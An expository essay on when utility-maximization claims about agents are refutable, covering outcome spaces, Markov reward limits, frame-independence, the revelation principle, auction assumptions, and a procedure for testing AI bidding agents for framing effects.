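On each occasion the shopper could have bought the other basket and had $2 left for more fruit. If more fruit is better, the shopper must strictly prefer each basket to the other, which is a contradiction. Without that assumption the purchases show nothing, because a shopper who is indifferent to fruit could buy any basket.

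Money makes even simple questions informative. A bidder asked whether it would buy an advertising slot at each whole-dollar price from $1 to $10 can answer in 1,024 ways. If it cares only about the slot and the money, and prefers to pay less, it says yes up to some price and no above it, which leaves 11 possible sets of answers.

### Four outcome spaces

A narrower outcome space usually rules out more, but it may also rule out sensible behavior. To compare spaces, suppose an experimenter offers the robot each pair of complete runs. There are six pairs, so there are 64 possible patterns of choice. All 64 fit some utility function if the outcome includes the pair on offer, and 24 do if the outcome is the complete run. The first three rows below narrow the space further. The doors involve no money, so the last row uses the ten prices. The counts assume that the agent is not indifferent between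 outcomes that the listed kind of utility can rank freely.

| Utility depends on | Patterns that fit | What it forbids | What it wrongly forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| the final state | 8 of 64 | caring how the agent got there | paying to see Paris and then to come home |
| future states only | 12 of 64 | letting the past change which continuation is better | returning a favour |
| a reward summed over states | 8 of 64 | letting one step change what another is worth | wanting exactly one of two slots |
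| goods with money | 11 of 1,024 | buying at $7 but not at $5 | refusing a bargain from a seller one despises |

For the robot, the final state is the last door it used. If only the final state counts, a traveller who pays for a trip to Paris has wasted her money, since she ends up back at home with less of it. This outcome space also rules out caring about promises or honesty along the way, except where breaking a promise changes the final state. An auction designer might welcome that, since a bidder who cares only about who ends up with the slot and the money will not care how the rules were worded.

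The 8 in the first row is large for so coarse a space because some histories are tied. If only the last door matters, LL and RL are tied, and so are LR and RR, and the claim allows either choice within each pair. The penny helps here too, because a robot that gives up a penny to get LL instead of RL cares about more than the last door.

#### Future states only

Under this restriction, an agent compares two continuations in the same way whatever happened before. The traveller may now enjoy Paris, because Paris was still ahead of her when she bought the ticket. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call the condition memorylessness and prove what it does to the utility function. Each step has a reward and a positive multiplier, and

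utility of a run = reward of its first step + multiplier × utility of the rest.

An agent's preferences then need two numbers per step in place of one number for every possible run.

The multiplier lets an early step increase the gains and losses from later ones. Suppose the robot gains 1 by going left at the second choice and loses 1 by going right, and both amounts double if it started with the right door. The four runs are worth 2 for RL, 1 for LL, −1 for LR and −2 for RR. Left is the better second choice whichever door the robot took first, so it doesn't need to remember the first door to choose well.

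An agent with such preferences ignores sunk costs, and it also doesn't repay a kindness just because it received one. A parent who took one child to the cinema last week and takes the other this week also violates the condition. Adding "whose turn it is" to the description of the present state makes the parent's choices consistent with the condition, and debts and promises can be handled the same way.

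#### A reward summed over states

Reinforcement learning usually adds up rewards with no multiplier except a fixed discount for delay. If the robot's utility is one number for the first door plus another for the second, 8 patterns are possible. If the same door also earns the same reward both times, only the number of left doors matters and 4 patterns remain.

A reward is Markov if it depends only on the current state and action, and possibly on the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks such rewards can express. Markov rewards cannot express the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. No Markov reward makes the four policies of always going left, right, up or down strictly better than all the others, because the position does not record which way the agent has been heading.

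Another of their examples has a proof short enough to give here. In the robot's terms, the task is to use a different door each time, so LR and RL should be the two best runs. Let f be the reward for the first door and g the reward for the second, and let M be the best total. Then

f(L) + g(R) = M and f(R) + g(L) = M.

Add the two equations and regroup:

[f(L) + g(L)] + [f(R) + g(R)] = 2M.

Neither bracket can exceed M, so both equal M. But the brackets are the totals for the incorrect runs, LL and RR, which were supposed to be lower. Any rewards that make both correct runs optimal therefore also make the incorrect ones optimal.

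A bidding agent can face this problem. Suppose two identical advertising slots are sold one after the other, and the customer wants only one and doesn't mind which. If the reward for each auction depends only on that auction's result, the rewards cannot make "the first only" and "the second only" the two best outcomes. Including in the state whether the agent already holds a slot fixes this.

Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no reward function that made exactly those policies optimal. The fraction that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) adds three classes that include tasks no such reward can express: multi-objective tasks, risk-sensitive tasks,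 and modal tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does.

Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that either finds a suitable reward function or establishes that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments even though no single function works in all of them. So if a vendor says that an agent maximizes a reward in every auction it enters, but fits a new function to each auction, the vendor has not shown that one function covers them all.

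Enlarging the state fixes the failures on the grid, at the doors and in the sale of the two slots, but each enlargement makes the claim rule out less. If the state records everything, it is the same as the full history. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests ways to express preferences that extend over time. One is the reward machine, which keeps a limited record of what has happened so far and bases the reward on it. The claim stays refutable if the record is limited in size and whoever makes the claim says beforehand what goes into the record.

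#### Goods with money

The last space contains what the agent gets and what it pays. It rules out the fruit trader who pays a penny per swap and ends up with the apple it started with, even without assuming strict preferences. Auctions need a version of this space, with allocations and payments as the outcomes. It is wrong for anyone who cares about how a purchase comes about, such as a buyer who would pay $10 for a slot from one seller and nothing for the same slot from another. Describing that buyer accurately requires including the seller in the outcome, and someone then has to decide which other details to allow.

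### Who decides which differences count?

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, described a dinner guest who would like an apple but takes nothing if the fruit bowl holds only one. If there are two, the guest takes one. These choices violate contraction consistency, the condition that an agent who picks an option from a menu still picks it after someone removes other options.

A guest who would take one of two apples but declines when only one is left isn't confused, because taking the last apple is rude. Sen concluded that choices alone can't show whether somebody is consistent, because that depends on what the person is trying to do. One reply is to treat "the last apple" and "an apple with another left in the bowl" as different outcomes, so that the guest breaks no consistency condition. The worry is that anyone's choices could be excused this way.

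The guest's excuse about manners is respectable because it still rules out most patterns of choice. Suppose a host offers the guest five kinds of fruit, each once as a single piece and once with a second piece beside it. These ten bowls give 1,024 possible patterns of taking and leaving. A guest without manners takes every fruit they like, and a guest with manners does the same except when it is the last piece. Each kind of guest can produce 32 patterns, depending on which fruits they like. Both lists include taking nothing, so together they contain 63 patterns. If every bowl counts as its own outcome, all 1,024 patterns fit some utility function. The excuse also leads to new predictions, for instance that the guest will take a lone apple after hearing that there are more in the kitchen.

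#### Broome's rule

John Broome proposed a general test for such excuses. Outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In his example, Maurice chooses visiting Rome over mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and staying at home over Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he chooses mountaineering over staying at home, because staying would be cowardly. His choices form a cycle unless "staying at home after turning down the mountains" differs from "staying at home after turning down Rome". By Broome's test they differ if the cowardice makes it rational to prefer one to the other, and Maurice can at least argue that it does.

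The bidder who offers 7 under one wording of the rules and 3 under another is harder to defend as consistent. A change in wording doesn't make the same slot at the same price any better for the customer. By Broome's rule the outcomes are therefore the same, and the bidder is inconsistent.

Broome's rule conflicts with a view that many philosophers take from David Hume, that reason can criticize a set of preferences for being inconsistent but cannot criticize any single preference. Under the rule, some differences do not justify a preference, which is the kind of judgment these philosophers reject. Broome answers that they can't have the consistency conditions without such judgments, because if any difference can justify a preference, no choices are inconsistent. The fruit bowl example supports him, since the count stays at 1,024 unless outcomes are limited in some way.

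His rule is less suited to prediction, because a standard for what agents should care about can leave out things they do care about. A bidder might avoid prices that contain the digit 4 out of superstition. If superstition does not justify a preference, the rule treats a slot at $4 and a slot at $5 as differing only by a dollar, so it counts the bidder as irrational for refusing the slot at $4 and taking it at $5. That may be fair, but the seller still needs to know that the bidder will refuse to pay $4.

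#### Dreier's worry

James Dreier argued in *Rational preference* (1996) that distinguishing outcomes finely threatens to make the axioms trivial. For example, to make his choices transitive, Maurice has to prefer staying at home after turning down Rome to staying at home after turning down the mountains. No one could offer him that choice, because by the time he is at home he has already turned down one or the other, so no behaviour could reveal or refute the preference. Whenever three choices made on three occasions seem intransitive, someone can reply that the options were not quite the same.

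Dreier's solution is to ask Maurice whether he was thinking of the two ways of staying at home as different. If he says he was not, his preferences really are intransitive. Asking brings in evidence beyond his choices and respects the point that the distinctions should be the agent's own. But a person who has just been caught in a cycle has a strong reason to make up a distinction, and a language model will readily supply one on request. Asking before the choices is therefore more useful than asking after them. For an AI bidder, this means that before the test the vendor hands over a written list of what the bidder's utility may depend on, and cannot add to it afterwards.

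On Dreier's view, "maximize expected utility" is also misleading as advice, because people whose preferences violate the axioms have no utility function to maximize, while those who satisfy them are already maximizing one. The useful advice is to attend to the axioms. For a designer, the equivalent is to ask which conditions an agent satisfies, and over which outcomes, rather than whether it maximizes utility.

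#### Can exploitation settle it?

According to a summary by Riley Harris, Adam Bales argues in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023) that three claims are false: that advanced AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, and that we can predict agents that maximize expected utility. Together, these claims might have let us set aside the philosophers' question, because a trader who pays for a series of trades that returns it to where it started loses money however it describes its outcomes.

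Only the third depends on outcomes. An observer who knew for certain that an agent maximized expected utility could predict nothing from that alone, because even the circular trader maximizes some utility function over histories. Calling the trader's payments a loss assumes that it cares about money and not about the sequence of swaps. An analyst must therefore choose an outcome space before identifying exploitation, and so cannot use exploitation to make that choice.

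Bales takes the failure of the argument as a lesson in how to model AI systems, not as a sign that expected utility is useless for thinking about them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who find expected utility analyses "only weakly informative about AI behavior", recommend studying how AI systems work inside and the economic or evolutionary pressures on them. Either kind of evidence could support a particular outcome space. One example is a record of which results a developer scored during training.

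Choosing an outcome space is easier for a designer than for a philosopher, because the designer only has to identify which differences would spoil the auction if bidders responded to them, not establish what it is rational to want. The designer must leave those differences out of the outcome space, and a bidder who responds to them fails the test, even if it has a good reason.

A claim can rule out more than 99.9% of possible behaviour and still allow the kind the designer most needs to exclude. Suppose the designer asks a bidder the ten yes-or-no questions about prices twice, in two wordings. There are now 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible patterns of answers. Leaving exact ties aside, 11 of them fit a utility that depends only on the slot and the money, and 121 fit a utility that may also depend on the wording. If the bidder's answers fit, Selten's measure is 0.99999 for the narrower claim and 0.99988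 for the wider one. These scores are nearly equal, but the wider claim allows a bidder to pay up to $9 under one wording and no more than $2 under the other.

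## What mechanism design needs from an agent's preferences

If a bidder will pay up to $9 for an advertising slot under one wording of the rules but no more than $2 under another, the bidder has no single value for an auction to reveal. Mechanism design excludes such bidders by assuming frame-independence, which means an agent ranks pairs of allocation and payment the same way whatever mechanism, message or wording leads to them. Theorists usually make this assumption through their notation. For example, *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules* (Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin, 1979) defines each agent's preferences only over a set of outcomes, so its theorems can be stated without mentioning framing.

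### Stating the condition

A mechanism g turns the participants' messages into a pair (x, p), an allocation and a list of payments. Hold the other participants' messages fixed. Frame-independence then requires the following:

If message m in mechanism g and message m′ in mechanism g′ both lead to (x, p), the agent is indifferent between sending m in g and sending m′ in g′, however either is worded.

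An agent with transitive preferences that meets this condition ranks pairs the same way in every mechanism. Suppose it prefers winning at $7 to losing in a sealed auction. The condition makes it indifferent between winning at $7 in that auction and in a clock auction, and between losing in one and losing in the other. By transitivity, it also prefers winning at $7 to losing in the clock auction.

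The condition allows an agent's bid to vary across auction formats. A bidder with a value of 10 should bid 10 in a second-price auction and less in a first-price auction, because the same bid leads to different payments.

Indifference between two wordings is hard to observe, so a version about choices is more useful. Once the other messages are fixed, each message the agent could send leads to some pair, and these pairs make up its menu. In a second-price auction against a rival bid of 7, the menu of a bidder that ignores what the rival pays has two entries: win and pay 7, or lose and pay nothing. Frame-independence has three parts, each of which says that some change leaves the agent's choice alone:

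- Wording: if only the description of the rules changes, the agent ends up with the same pair.
- Procedure: if a mechanism with different messages or steps offers the same menu, the agent ends up with the same pair.
- Other options: if someone removes pairs that the agent did not choose, it still chooses the same pair, as contraction consistency requires.

An agent can meet any two of these without the third. A purchasing agent might pay no attention to wording or procedure and still violate contraction consistency. Say a publisher offers it three packages of advertising:

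| Package | Views | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 3,000 | $12 |
| Medium | 2,000 | $9 |
| Small | 1,000 | $6 |

The agent first discards any package that costs at least $5 more than another on offer, then takes the one with the most views among those left. When all three are on offer, it discards Large, because Small is $6 cheaper, and takes Medium. If the publisher withdraws Small, the agent switches to Large, even though it had not chosen Small before. *Four Essays on Implementation Theory* (Korpela, 2011) gives an abstract example with the same pattern, from a model in which people apply one criterion after another until a single option remains.

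The reverse is also possible. De Clippel (2012) points out in *Behavioral Implementation* that a person's choices can satisfy contraction consistency under each framing and still change from one framing to the next.

Contraction consistency matters because it rules out cycles. The purchasing agent takes Large over Medium, Medium over Small, and Small over Large. A contraction-consistent agent that always chooses exactly one option cannot do this. If it chose a package from all three, it would also have to choose that package over each of the others, but in a cycle it rejects every package in favor of another. Its choices therefore come from a single strict ranking. If the agent may be willing to take several options from the same menu, a ranking requires a further condition, but the revelation principle does not.

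### The revelation principle

Auctions can have any number of rounds and any kind of message, so the possible designs are endless. The revelation principle lets a designer consider only direct mechanisms. If some mechanism gives every participant a dominant strategy, whatever the participant's preferences, then a direct mechanism produces the same outcomes and makes truthful reporting dominant.

The idea is to have the participant report its preferences to a machine, which then sends the original mechanism the message that a participant with those preferences would have sent. If bidders in a clock auction report their values to a machine that stays in or drops out for them, the result is a sealed-bid second-price auction.

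In the proof, an agent's type means its true preferences, such as a bidder's value in an auction. Let s(t) be a dominant message for type t in the original mechanism g. In the direct mechanism h, each agent reports a type, and h converts each report t into the message s(t) and applies g. We consider an agent of type t and hold the others' reports fixed at arbitrary values.

1. In g, the agent faces some menu B. Since s(t) is dominant, the pair it leads to, which we can call z, is what the agent chooses from B. (This is the premise that g works.)
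2. In h, the agent can get only the pairs that follow from s(t′) for some type t′ that it could report. Call this menu D. Each s(t′) was already available in g, so D is part of B. A truthful report leads to s(t), so D contains z. (This follows from how h is built.)
3. The agent chose z from B, and D is a smaller menu that still contains z. It therefore chooses z from D. (Contraction consistency.)
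4. In g the agent got z by staying on a clock, say, and in h it gets z by filling in a form. It still chooses z. (Procedure.)
5. The form comes with new instructions. The agent still chooses z. (Wording.)
6. A truthful report leads to z, so no other report is better. The others' reports were arbitrary, so truth is dominant.

Dasgupta and colleagues cover lines 3 to 5 in one step. They write down what dominance means in g and substitute the definition of h. This works because the same ranking of outcomes applies to both mechanisms. Korpela replaces the ranking with choices from menus and shows that contraction consistency is enough for line 3, even if the agent's choices don't come from a complete ranking. The choices in his proof depend only on the menu, so he still assumes lines 4 and 5. Saran (2011) showed in *Menu-dependent preferences and revelation principle* that a weaker form of contraction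 consistency can be enough when participants rely on beliefs about each other.

#### When the direct mechanism offers less

The menu D in line 2 contains only the pairs that some type chose in the original mechanism. Suppose some of the publisher's customers are purchasing agents like the one above, and the rest only want the most views. From the full list, the purchasing agents take Medium, the others take Large, and nobody takes Small.

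Now the publisher replaces the list with a direct mechanism. It asks each customer which kind it is, and supplies Medium or Large accordingly. Without Small on offer, Large no longer looks too expensive to the purchasing agent, so the agent claims to be the other kind of customer to get it. The direct mechanism was meant to produce the same results as the list, but it fails to.

In Korpela's example, a seller has three products and earns most from the middle-priced one. There are two kinds of customer, and neither buys from a shop that offers only one product. When there is a choice, one kind buys the second-cheapest product and the other buys the second most expensive, so if the seller offers all three, everyone buys the middle one. A direct mechanism would give that product to both kinds, so it would offer nothing else and every customer would leave. To sell the middle product, the seller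 must also offer the two that nobody buys. For similar reasons, de Clippel's version of the revelation principle lets the designer keep "decoy messages" that no participant is supposed to send.

Violating contraction consistency doesn't always cause trouble. Korpela gives the exact condition for a rule that assigns an outcome to every combination of types. For any fixed types of the others, the agent must choose the outcome intended for its true type from the list of outcomes the rule would assign for each report it could make. The purchasing agent fails this condition because it chooses Large from a list of Medium and Large.

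#### Other dominant reports

Even with frame-independent agents, the principle guarantees only that the truthful report is one of the dominant reports. Dasgupta and colleagues construct an example with two players who are indifferent between some outcomes. The original mechanism always leads to an acceptable outcome. In the direct mechanism, each player also has an untruthful report that is dominant. If both players use these reports, the outcome is unacceptable, and another outcome would make someone better off and no one worse off. This cannot happen when all preferences are strict. If preferences include ties, the designer also has to assume that agents tell the truth when lying is just as good for them.

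### A bidder who enjoys underbidding

Suppose a bidder in a sealed second-price auction values the slot at 10 and also gains 4 from the act of bidding at most half that value. Its utility is 10 minus the price if it wins, plus 4 if it bid 5 or less, whether or not it wins.

If the rival bids 7, a truthful bid wins and yields 10 − 7 = 3, while a bid of 5 loses and yields 4. The bidder therefore bids 5, and the rival gets the slot and pays 5. If the rival bid truthfully, the slot goes to someone who values it at 7 instead of to the bidder, who values it at 10, and the seller receives 5 instead of 7. A designer who reads bids as values will also conclude that the slot is worth only 5 to this bidder.

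| Rival's bid | Utility from bidding 10 | Utility from bidding 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 11 |
| 5.50 | 4.50 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 12 | 0 | 4 |

A bid of 5 isn't dominant either. Against a rival bid between 5 and 6, the bidder would do better to bid its value. It therefore has to guess what the rival will do, which a strategy-proof auction is supposed to make unnecessary. If the act of underbidding were worth 5 or more, a bid of 5 would be best against every rival bid, and the bidder wouldn't have to guess.

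Like every agent, the bidder maximizes utility over histories, but its utility function can be stated in one sentence and predicts bids in auctions that nobody has run yet. The bidder could also satisfy all the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions if the outcomes include its bid, but the designer's inference would still be wrong.

Only the procedure part fails here. A clock auction has no number to submit, so this bidder gains nothing by leaving early. It is prepared to stay until the price reaches 10, and it wins at 7. It has a dominant strategy in the clock auction. The revelation principle would imply the same for the sealed auction, but line 4 of the proof does not hold for this bidder.

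Dasgupta and colleagues say that one advantage of truthful direct mechanisms is that the planner need not understand what motivates the agents beyond basic self-interest. That is true if the agents are frame-independent. Otherwise, the planner has to know whether they care about the form they fill in.

### What particular auctions require in addition

A bidder can rank allocations and payments the same way under every framing and still not suit a given auction, because many results also restrict what that ranking can be.

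#### Quasi-linear utility

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the second-price auction to several goods, or to a public project such as a bridge. Participants report a value for each possible allocation, and the mechanism picks the allocation with the highest total. Each participant then pays what its presence costs the others, which is the total they could have had without it minus the total they get. A participant's utility is therefore

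own value + others' reported total − others' best total without it.

A participant's report cannot change the last term. If the report is true, the mechanism maximizes the sum of the first two terms, so the participant cannot do better by lying.

This argument adds other people's values, in dollars, to the participant's own utility, so it works only if utility is quasi-linear. Holmstrom (1979) proved that when the possible preferences form a convex set, a designer who wants both truthful reports and the best allocation must use payments of this type.

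A budget limit is enough to break it. Suppose a publisher uses VCG to sell two identical slots. One bidder values each slot at $10 but has only $12 to spend, and two rivals want one slot each.

| Rivals' values | Bidder's price for one slot | Price for two | What the bidder wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 1 | 10 | two slots (utility 10, against 9 for one) |
| 7 and 6 | 6 | 13 | one slot (it can't pay 13) |

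The mechanism gives the bidder the second slot if its reported value for that slot exceeds the higher rival's value. In the first row, the bidder has to report more than 9 for the second slot to get both slots, while in the second row it has to report less than 7 to get only one. No report is best against both pairs of rivals, so the bidder has no dominant strategy, even though it doesn't care about wording, procedure or unchosen options.

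The budget would do no harm in a one-item second-price auction. The bidder can bid the most it is willing and able to pay, and this strategy is dominant as long as it prefers paying less to paying more.

#### Risk neutrality and independent values

Revenue equivalence is the result that, under certain assumptions, first-price and second-price auctions earn the seller the same amount on average. Take two bidders whose values are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $30. In the second-price auction, both bid their values, and the seller receives the lower one, which averages $10. In the first-price auction, each bidder does best by bidding half their value if the other does the same. The seller then receives half the higher value, and since the higher value averages $20, the seller again receives $10 on average.

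The bidders in this calculation are risk-neutral, meaning that they maximize average profit. If their utility is instead the square root of profit, they are risk-averse. In the first-price auction they then bid two-thirds of their values, giving up some profit for a better chance of winning, and the seller earns $13.33 on average. In the second-price auction they still bid their values, so the seller still earns $10 on average. A publisher that chooses a format on the grounds that all formats earn the same is therefore assuming that bidders are risk-neutral.

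Independence matters because it means a bidder learns nothing about its rival's value from its own, so a given bid has the same chance of winning whoever submits it. If values tend to be high together, a bidder with a high value should expect stiffer competition, and the seller may earn different amounts from the two formats.

#### Indifference to what others get

Frame-independence allows utility to depend on the whole allocation, including who else wins. Suppose a bidder values the slot at 10 and would lose 5 if its main competitor got it. If the competitor bids 12, the bidder would rather win and lose 2 than let the competitor win and lose 5. If a stranger bids 12, the bidder would rather let the stranger win. In a sealed auction the bidder submits one number, and no single number gives the right result in both cases.

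A bidder may care who else wins or what others pay. In a second-price auction, a bidder who expects to lose can bid above its own value to raise the winner's price. The standard analysis excludes both preferences by assuming that utility depends only on a bidder's own allocation and payment. A VCG mechanism can accommodate bidders who care who wins if it asks them for a value for every possible winner, but not bidders who care what others pay, because the argument for truthful reports depends on bidders being indifferent to others' payments.

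### What utility may depend on, and which rankings are allowed

Some assumptions about preferences limit what utility may depend on, as when the designer excludes wording from the outcome. Others limit how the agent may rank the remaining outcomes. In the earlier test with ten prices and two wordings, 11 patterns of answers fitted a utility that could not depend on the wording. If the designer also knew that the slot was worth at most $5 to anyone, only 6 of those patterns would remain.

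The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that limiting what utility may depend on is not enough by itself. Suppose a group has to choose one of three or more options, any of which could win, and its members may rank them in any order. Then the only strategy-proof rules that don't involve chance are dictatorships, which always pick a favourite of one particular person.

*Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard 1973) derives this from a more general theorem about game forms, which are games without utilities attached to the outcomes. The theorem states that only a trivial game form gives every player a dominant strategy whatever the players' utilities are. Those utilities depend only on outcomes, so every player in the theorem is frame-independent, and the difficulty comes entirely from allowing all rankings of the outcomes.

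Korpela illustrates manipulation with an election:

| Share of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 45% | a, b, c |
| 35% | b, a, c |
| 20% | c, b, a |

If everyone votes for their favourite, a wins with 45%. But c's supporters prefer b to a and can see from a poll that c has no chance. If they vote for b, b wins with 55%.

Suppose the candidates stand on a line in the order a, b, c from left to right. A voter's preferences are single-peaked if the voter has a favourite position and likes candidates less the further they are from it in either direction. This excludes the two rankings that put b last, which nobody in the election has. The designer can then ask each voter for a favourite and choose the median favourite. Counting from the left, a's supporters make up 45% of voters and b's bring the total to 80%, so the median is b.

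Nobody can gain by lying under this rule. Supporters of a are already on the far left and cannot pull the median any further left. If supporters of c claim to favour b, the median stays where it is, and if enough of them claim to favour a, it moves away from them. The same reasoning works for any number of options on a line, but the restriction becomes severe as the number grows. With five options, only 16 of the 120 strict rankings are single-peaked. *Maximal Domains for Strategy-proof or Maskin monotonic Choice Rules* (Bochet and Storcken, 2008) gives general conditions under which a set of preferences allows an efficient strategy-proof rule that is not a dictatorship.

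Some natural restrictions on preferences don't help. Dasgupta and colleagues considered an economy that divides fixed stocks of at least two goods among its members. Each person cares only about their own share, always wants more, and prefers a mixture of two equally good bundles to either bundle. Even so, any rule that is strategy-proof and always efficient is a dictatorship. Quasi-linearity is a much stronger restriction, and it makes the VCG mechanism possible, though the mechanism's payments need not add up to zero.

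The distinction affects what a designer can do about a bad bidder. If a bidder's ranking changes with the wording, it has no single ranking to report, and restricting which rankings are allowed won't give it one. If its ranking is stable but of a kind the auction wasn't designed for, such as one that reflects a budget limit, the designer can look for a mechanism that allows for it.

| Result | What utility may depend on | Further assumptions |
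|---|---|---|
| Revelation principle for dominant strategies | allocation and payments | none about which rankings are allowed |
| Bidding one's value in a one-item second-price auction | own allocation and payment | private value; paying less is better |
| Truthful reports in VCG | allocation and own payment | private values; quasi-linear utility |
| Equal average revenue in first-price and second-price auctions | own allocation and payment | quasi-linear utility; risk neutrality; independent private values drawn from the same distribution |
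| Truthful reports under the median rule | the option chosen | single-peaked preferences |
| Only dictatorships are strategy-proof (Gibbard-Satterthwaite) | the option chosen | three or more options; all rankings allowed; no chance in the rule |

### When beliefs and attitudes to risk are unknown

Many auctions, including first-price auctions, give bidders no useful dominant strategy. Economists then usually predict a Bayesian equilibrium, in which each participant's strategy maximizes its expected utility given the others' strategies and its beliefs about their types. Ledyard (1986), in *The scope of the hypothesis of Bayesian equilibrium*, asked what behaviour this prediction rules out.

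He proved that in a game where players give every combination of types some positive probability, any strategies that are not dominated form an equilibrium after some increasing transformation of each player's utility function. A strategy is dominated if another one never does worse and sometimes does better. An increasing transformation keeps the player's ranking of outcomes but can change how much better one outcome is than another, and therefore the player's attitude to risk. So if an observer knows how the players rank outcomes but not how they feel about risk, equilibrium excludes only dominated behaviour.

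A first-price auction shows how an attitude to risk can excuse a bid. A bidder has a value of 10 and believes that the rival's bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. A bid of b then wins with probability b/10 and earns 10 − b. If utility is profit raised to a power k, the best bid is 10/(1 + k):

| Power k | Attitude to risk | Best bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | strongly averse | 9 |
| 1 | neutral | 5 |
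| 4 | seeks risk | 2 |

Every bid between 0 and 10 is best for some k, and all these utility functions rank profits in the same order. A vendor whose agent bids 9 or 2 can claim that the agent is maximizing expected utility, and a single such bid is not enough to disprove the claim.

Beliefs are just as flexible. Zambrano (2004), in *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory*, describes someone who decides each day whether to carry an umbrella. Their utility is 1 if they have an umbrella in the rain or none in the sun, and 0 otherwise. An observer sees each choice but not the person's expectations. On days when the person leaves the umbrella at home, the observer can suppose that they gave sunshine a probability of 3/4, and on other days 1/4. Every sequence of choices then maximizes expected utility, even if the person carries the umbrella only on sunny days.

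Utility in this example depends only on the umbrella and the weather, so the outcome space is narrow. The claim still rules nothing out, because nothing limits the agent's beliefs. Zambrano proves the general version for an observer who knows neither the agent's utility nor its beliefs, and calls it an extreme benchmark. Knowing more about either can make the claim refutable. The vendor of a bidding agent therefore has to specify the agent's attitude to risk and how it forms expectations, as well as its outcome space, before bids in a first-price auction can count against the claim.

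In a second-price auction the designer needs much less, because any bid other than one's value is dominated, and neither unusual beliefs nor a taste for risk can justify it. But a bid of 5 from a bidder with a value of 10 is dominated only if utility depends on just the slot and the money. It isn't dominated if the bidder may also enjoy underbidding, as the earlier payoffs show. The second-price auction is therefore a sharp test of an agent only if frame-independence is part of the claim.

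### Consistent bidders with bad aims

Frame-independence places no limit on what an agent wants. Suppose a fraudster wants the advertising slot to sell fake medicine, expects to make $10 from it, and bids $10 in every format and under every wording. Auction theory describes this kind of bidder. The second-price auction reveals the fraudster's value and gives them the slot if nobody bids more. A VCG mechanism would count the fraudster's $10 in the total it maximizes but leave out the losses of the people who buy the medicine, because they aren't bidding.

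An AI agent can also be consistent in pursuing the wrong value. If the slot is worth $10 to the customer, but the agent behaves in every auction as if it were worth $15, the agent passes any test that varies only the framing. It reports its own ranking truthfully, yet the customer may pay $14 for something worth $10. Checking whether the agent's values match the customer's requires a separate test.

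## How to test whether choices depend on the framing

A designer can test frame-independence by offering an agent the same menu of allocation and payment pairs in different ways. Bernheim and Rangel, in *Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics*, point out that standard economics assumes choices do not depend on such differences. If the agent chooses differently under two framings of even one menu, the assumption is false, provided the framings did not change the options themselves.

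### The procedure

1. Write down the menu of allocations and payments.
2. Reword the rules and leave everything else alone.
3. Change the procedure and keep the menu.
4. Add or remove options that the agent did not choose.
5. Infer the agent's value from one mechanism and predict what it will do in another.

Suppose a publisher sells one advertising slot and the agent's only rival is a program that bids an amount r set by the designer. Three formats then offer the agent the same menu: win and pay r, or lose and pay nothing.

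| Format | What the agent does | When it gets the slot for r |
|---|---|---|
| sealed second-price auction | submits a number | the number is above r |
| ascending clock | stays or leaves at each price | it is still in when the rival leaves at r |
| posted price of r | says yes or no | it says yes |

The designer runs all three formats with r at each whole dollar from $1 to $10 and records only whether the agent got the slot. An agent that gets it for $7 on the clock but not in the sealed auction fails the test. The formats must also give the agent the same information about the slot. If a clock shows when other bidders leave, the agent may learn something about what the slot is worth, so the clock should hide this, as the one in Zhu and colleagues' experiments did.

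Going from a sealed bid to a clock changes both the wording and the procedure. To separate them, the designer can keep the sealed bid but describe it as a clock, for example by asking for the price at which a program should leave the auction on the agent's behalf. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, ran a comparison of this kind on language models, following earlier experiments with people. The agent is responding to the wording if the description alone changes its bid, and to the procedure if its behaviour changes only when it has to answer price by price.

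Step 4 needs a longer menu. The purchasing agent described earlier takes the Medium advertising package from the full list but Large once Small is gone. Removing Large instead would not reveal the inconsistency, because the agent still takes Medium over Small. The designer should therefore try the full list and all three pairs. There are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 ways to choose from these four menus, and only 6 satisfy contraction consistency. An extra package may also carry information, for instance that the publisher is large, so the designer should tell the agent that a random draw decided which packages are on the list.

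For step 5, suppose the agent accepts posted prices up to $7 and refuses prices of $8 or more, so its value is between $7 and $8. Before running the auctions, the designer writes down the prediction that the agent will bid between $7 and $8 in a sealed second-price auction and drop out of a clock auction in the same range. For a first-price auction, the designer predicts only that the agent will not bid above $8, because its best bid below that depends on its beliefs about rivals.

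Experimenters can give each framing to a separate copy of an AI agent, so that no copy has seen the other framings. People remember their earlier answers, so experimenters can give each framing to a different group of people instead. But they then see only group averages, which stay the same if a new wording raises half the bids and lowers the other half by the same amount.

### Buying at 6 and refusing at 4

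An agent buys a slot when the price is 6 and refuses the same slot when the price is 4. If buying gives it utility v minus the price and refusing gives it 0, the purchase requires v ≥ 6 and the refusal requires v ≤ 4, so no single value of v fits both choices.

The general condition comes from the same steps. Let the agent choose quantity q₁ at price p₁ and quantity q₂ at price p₂, and let u(q) be the value of quantity q. Each choice has to be at least as good as the other one at the price the agent faced:

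u(q₁) − p₁q₁ ≥ u(q₂) − p₁q₂

u(q₂) − p₂q₂ ≥ u(q₁) − p₂q₁

Adding these removes u and leaves

(p₁ − p₂)(q₁ − q₂) ≤ 0.

If some u fits a buyer's choices, the buyer never buys more at the higher price. For the agent above, the left side of the inequality is (6 − 4)(1 − 0) = 2, which is positive, so no u fits.

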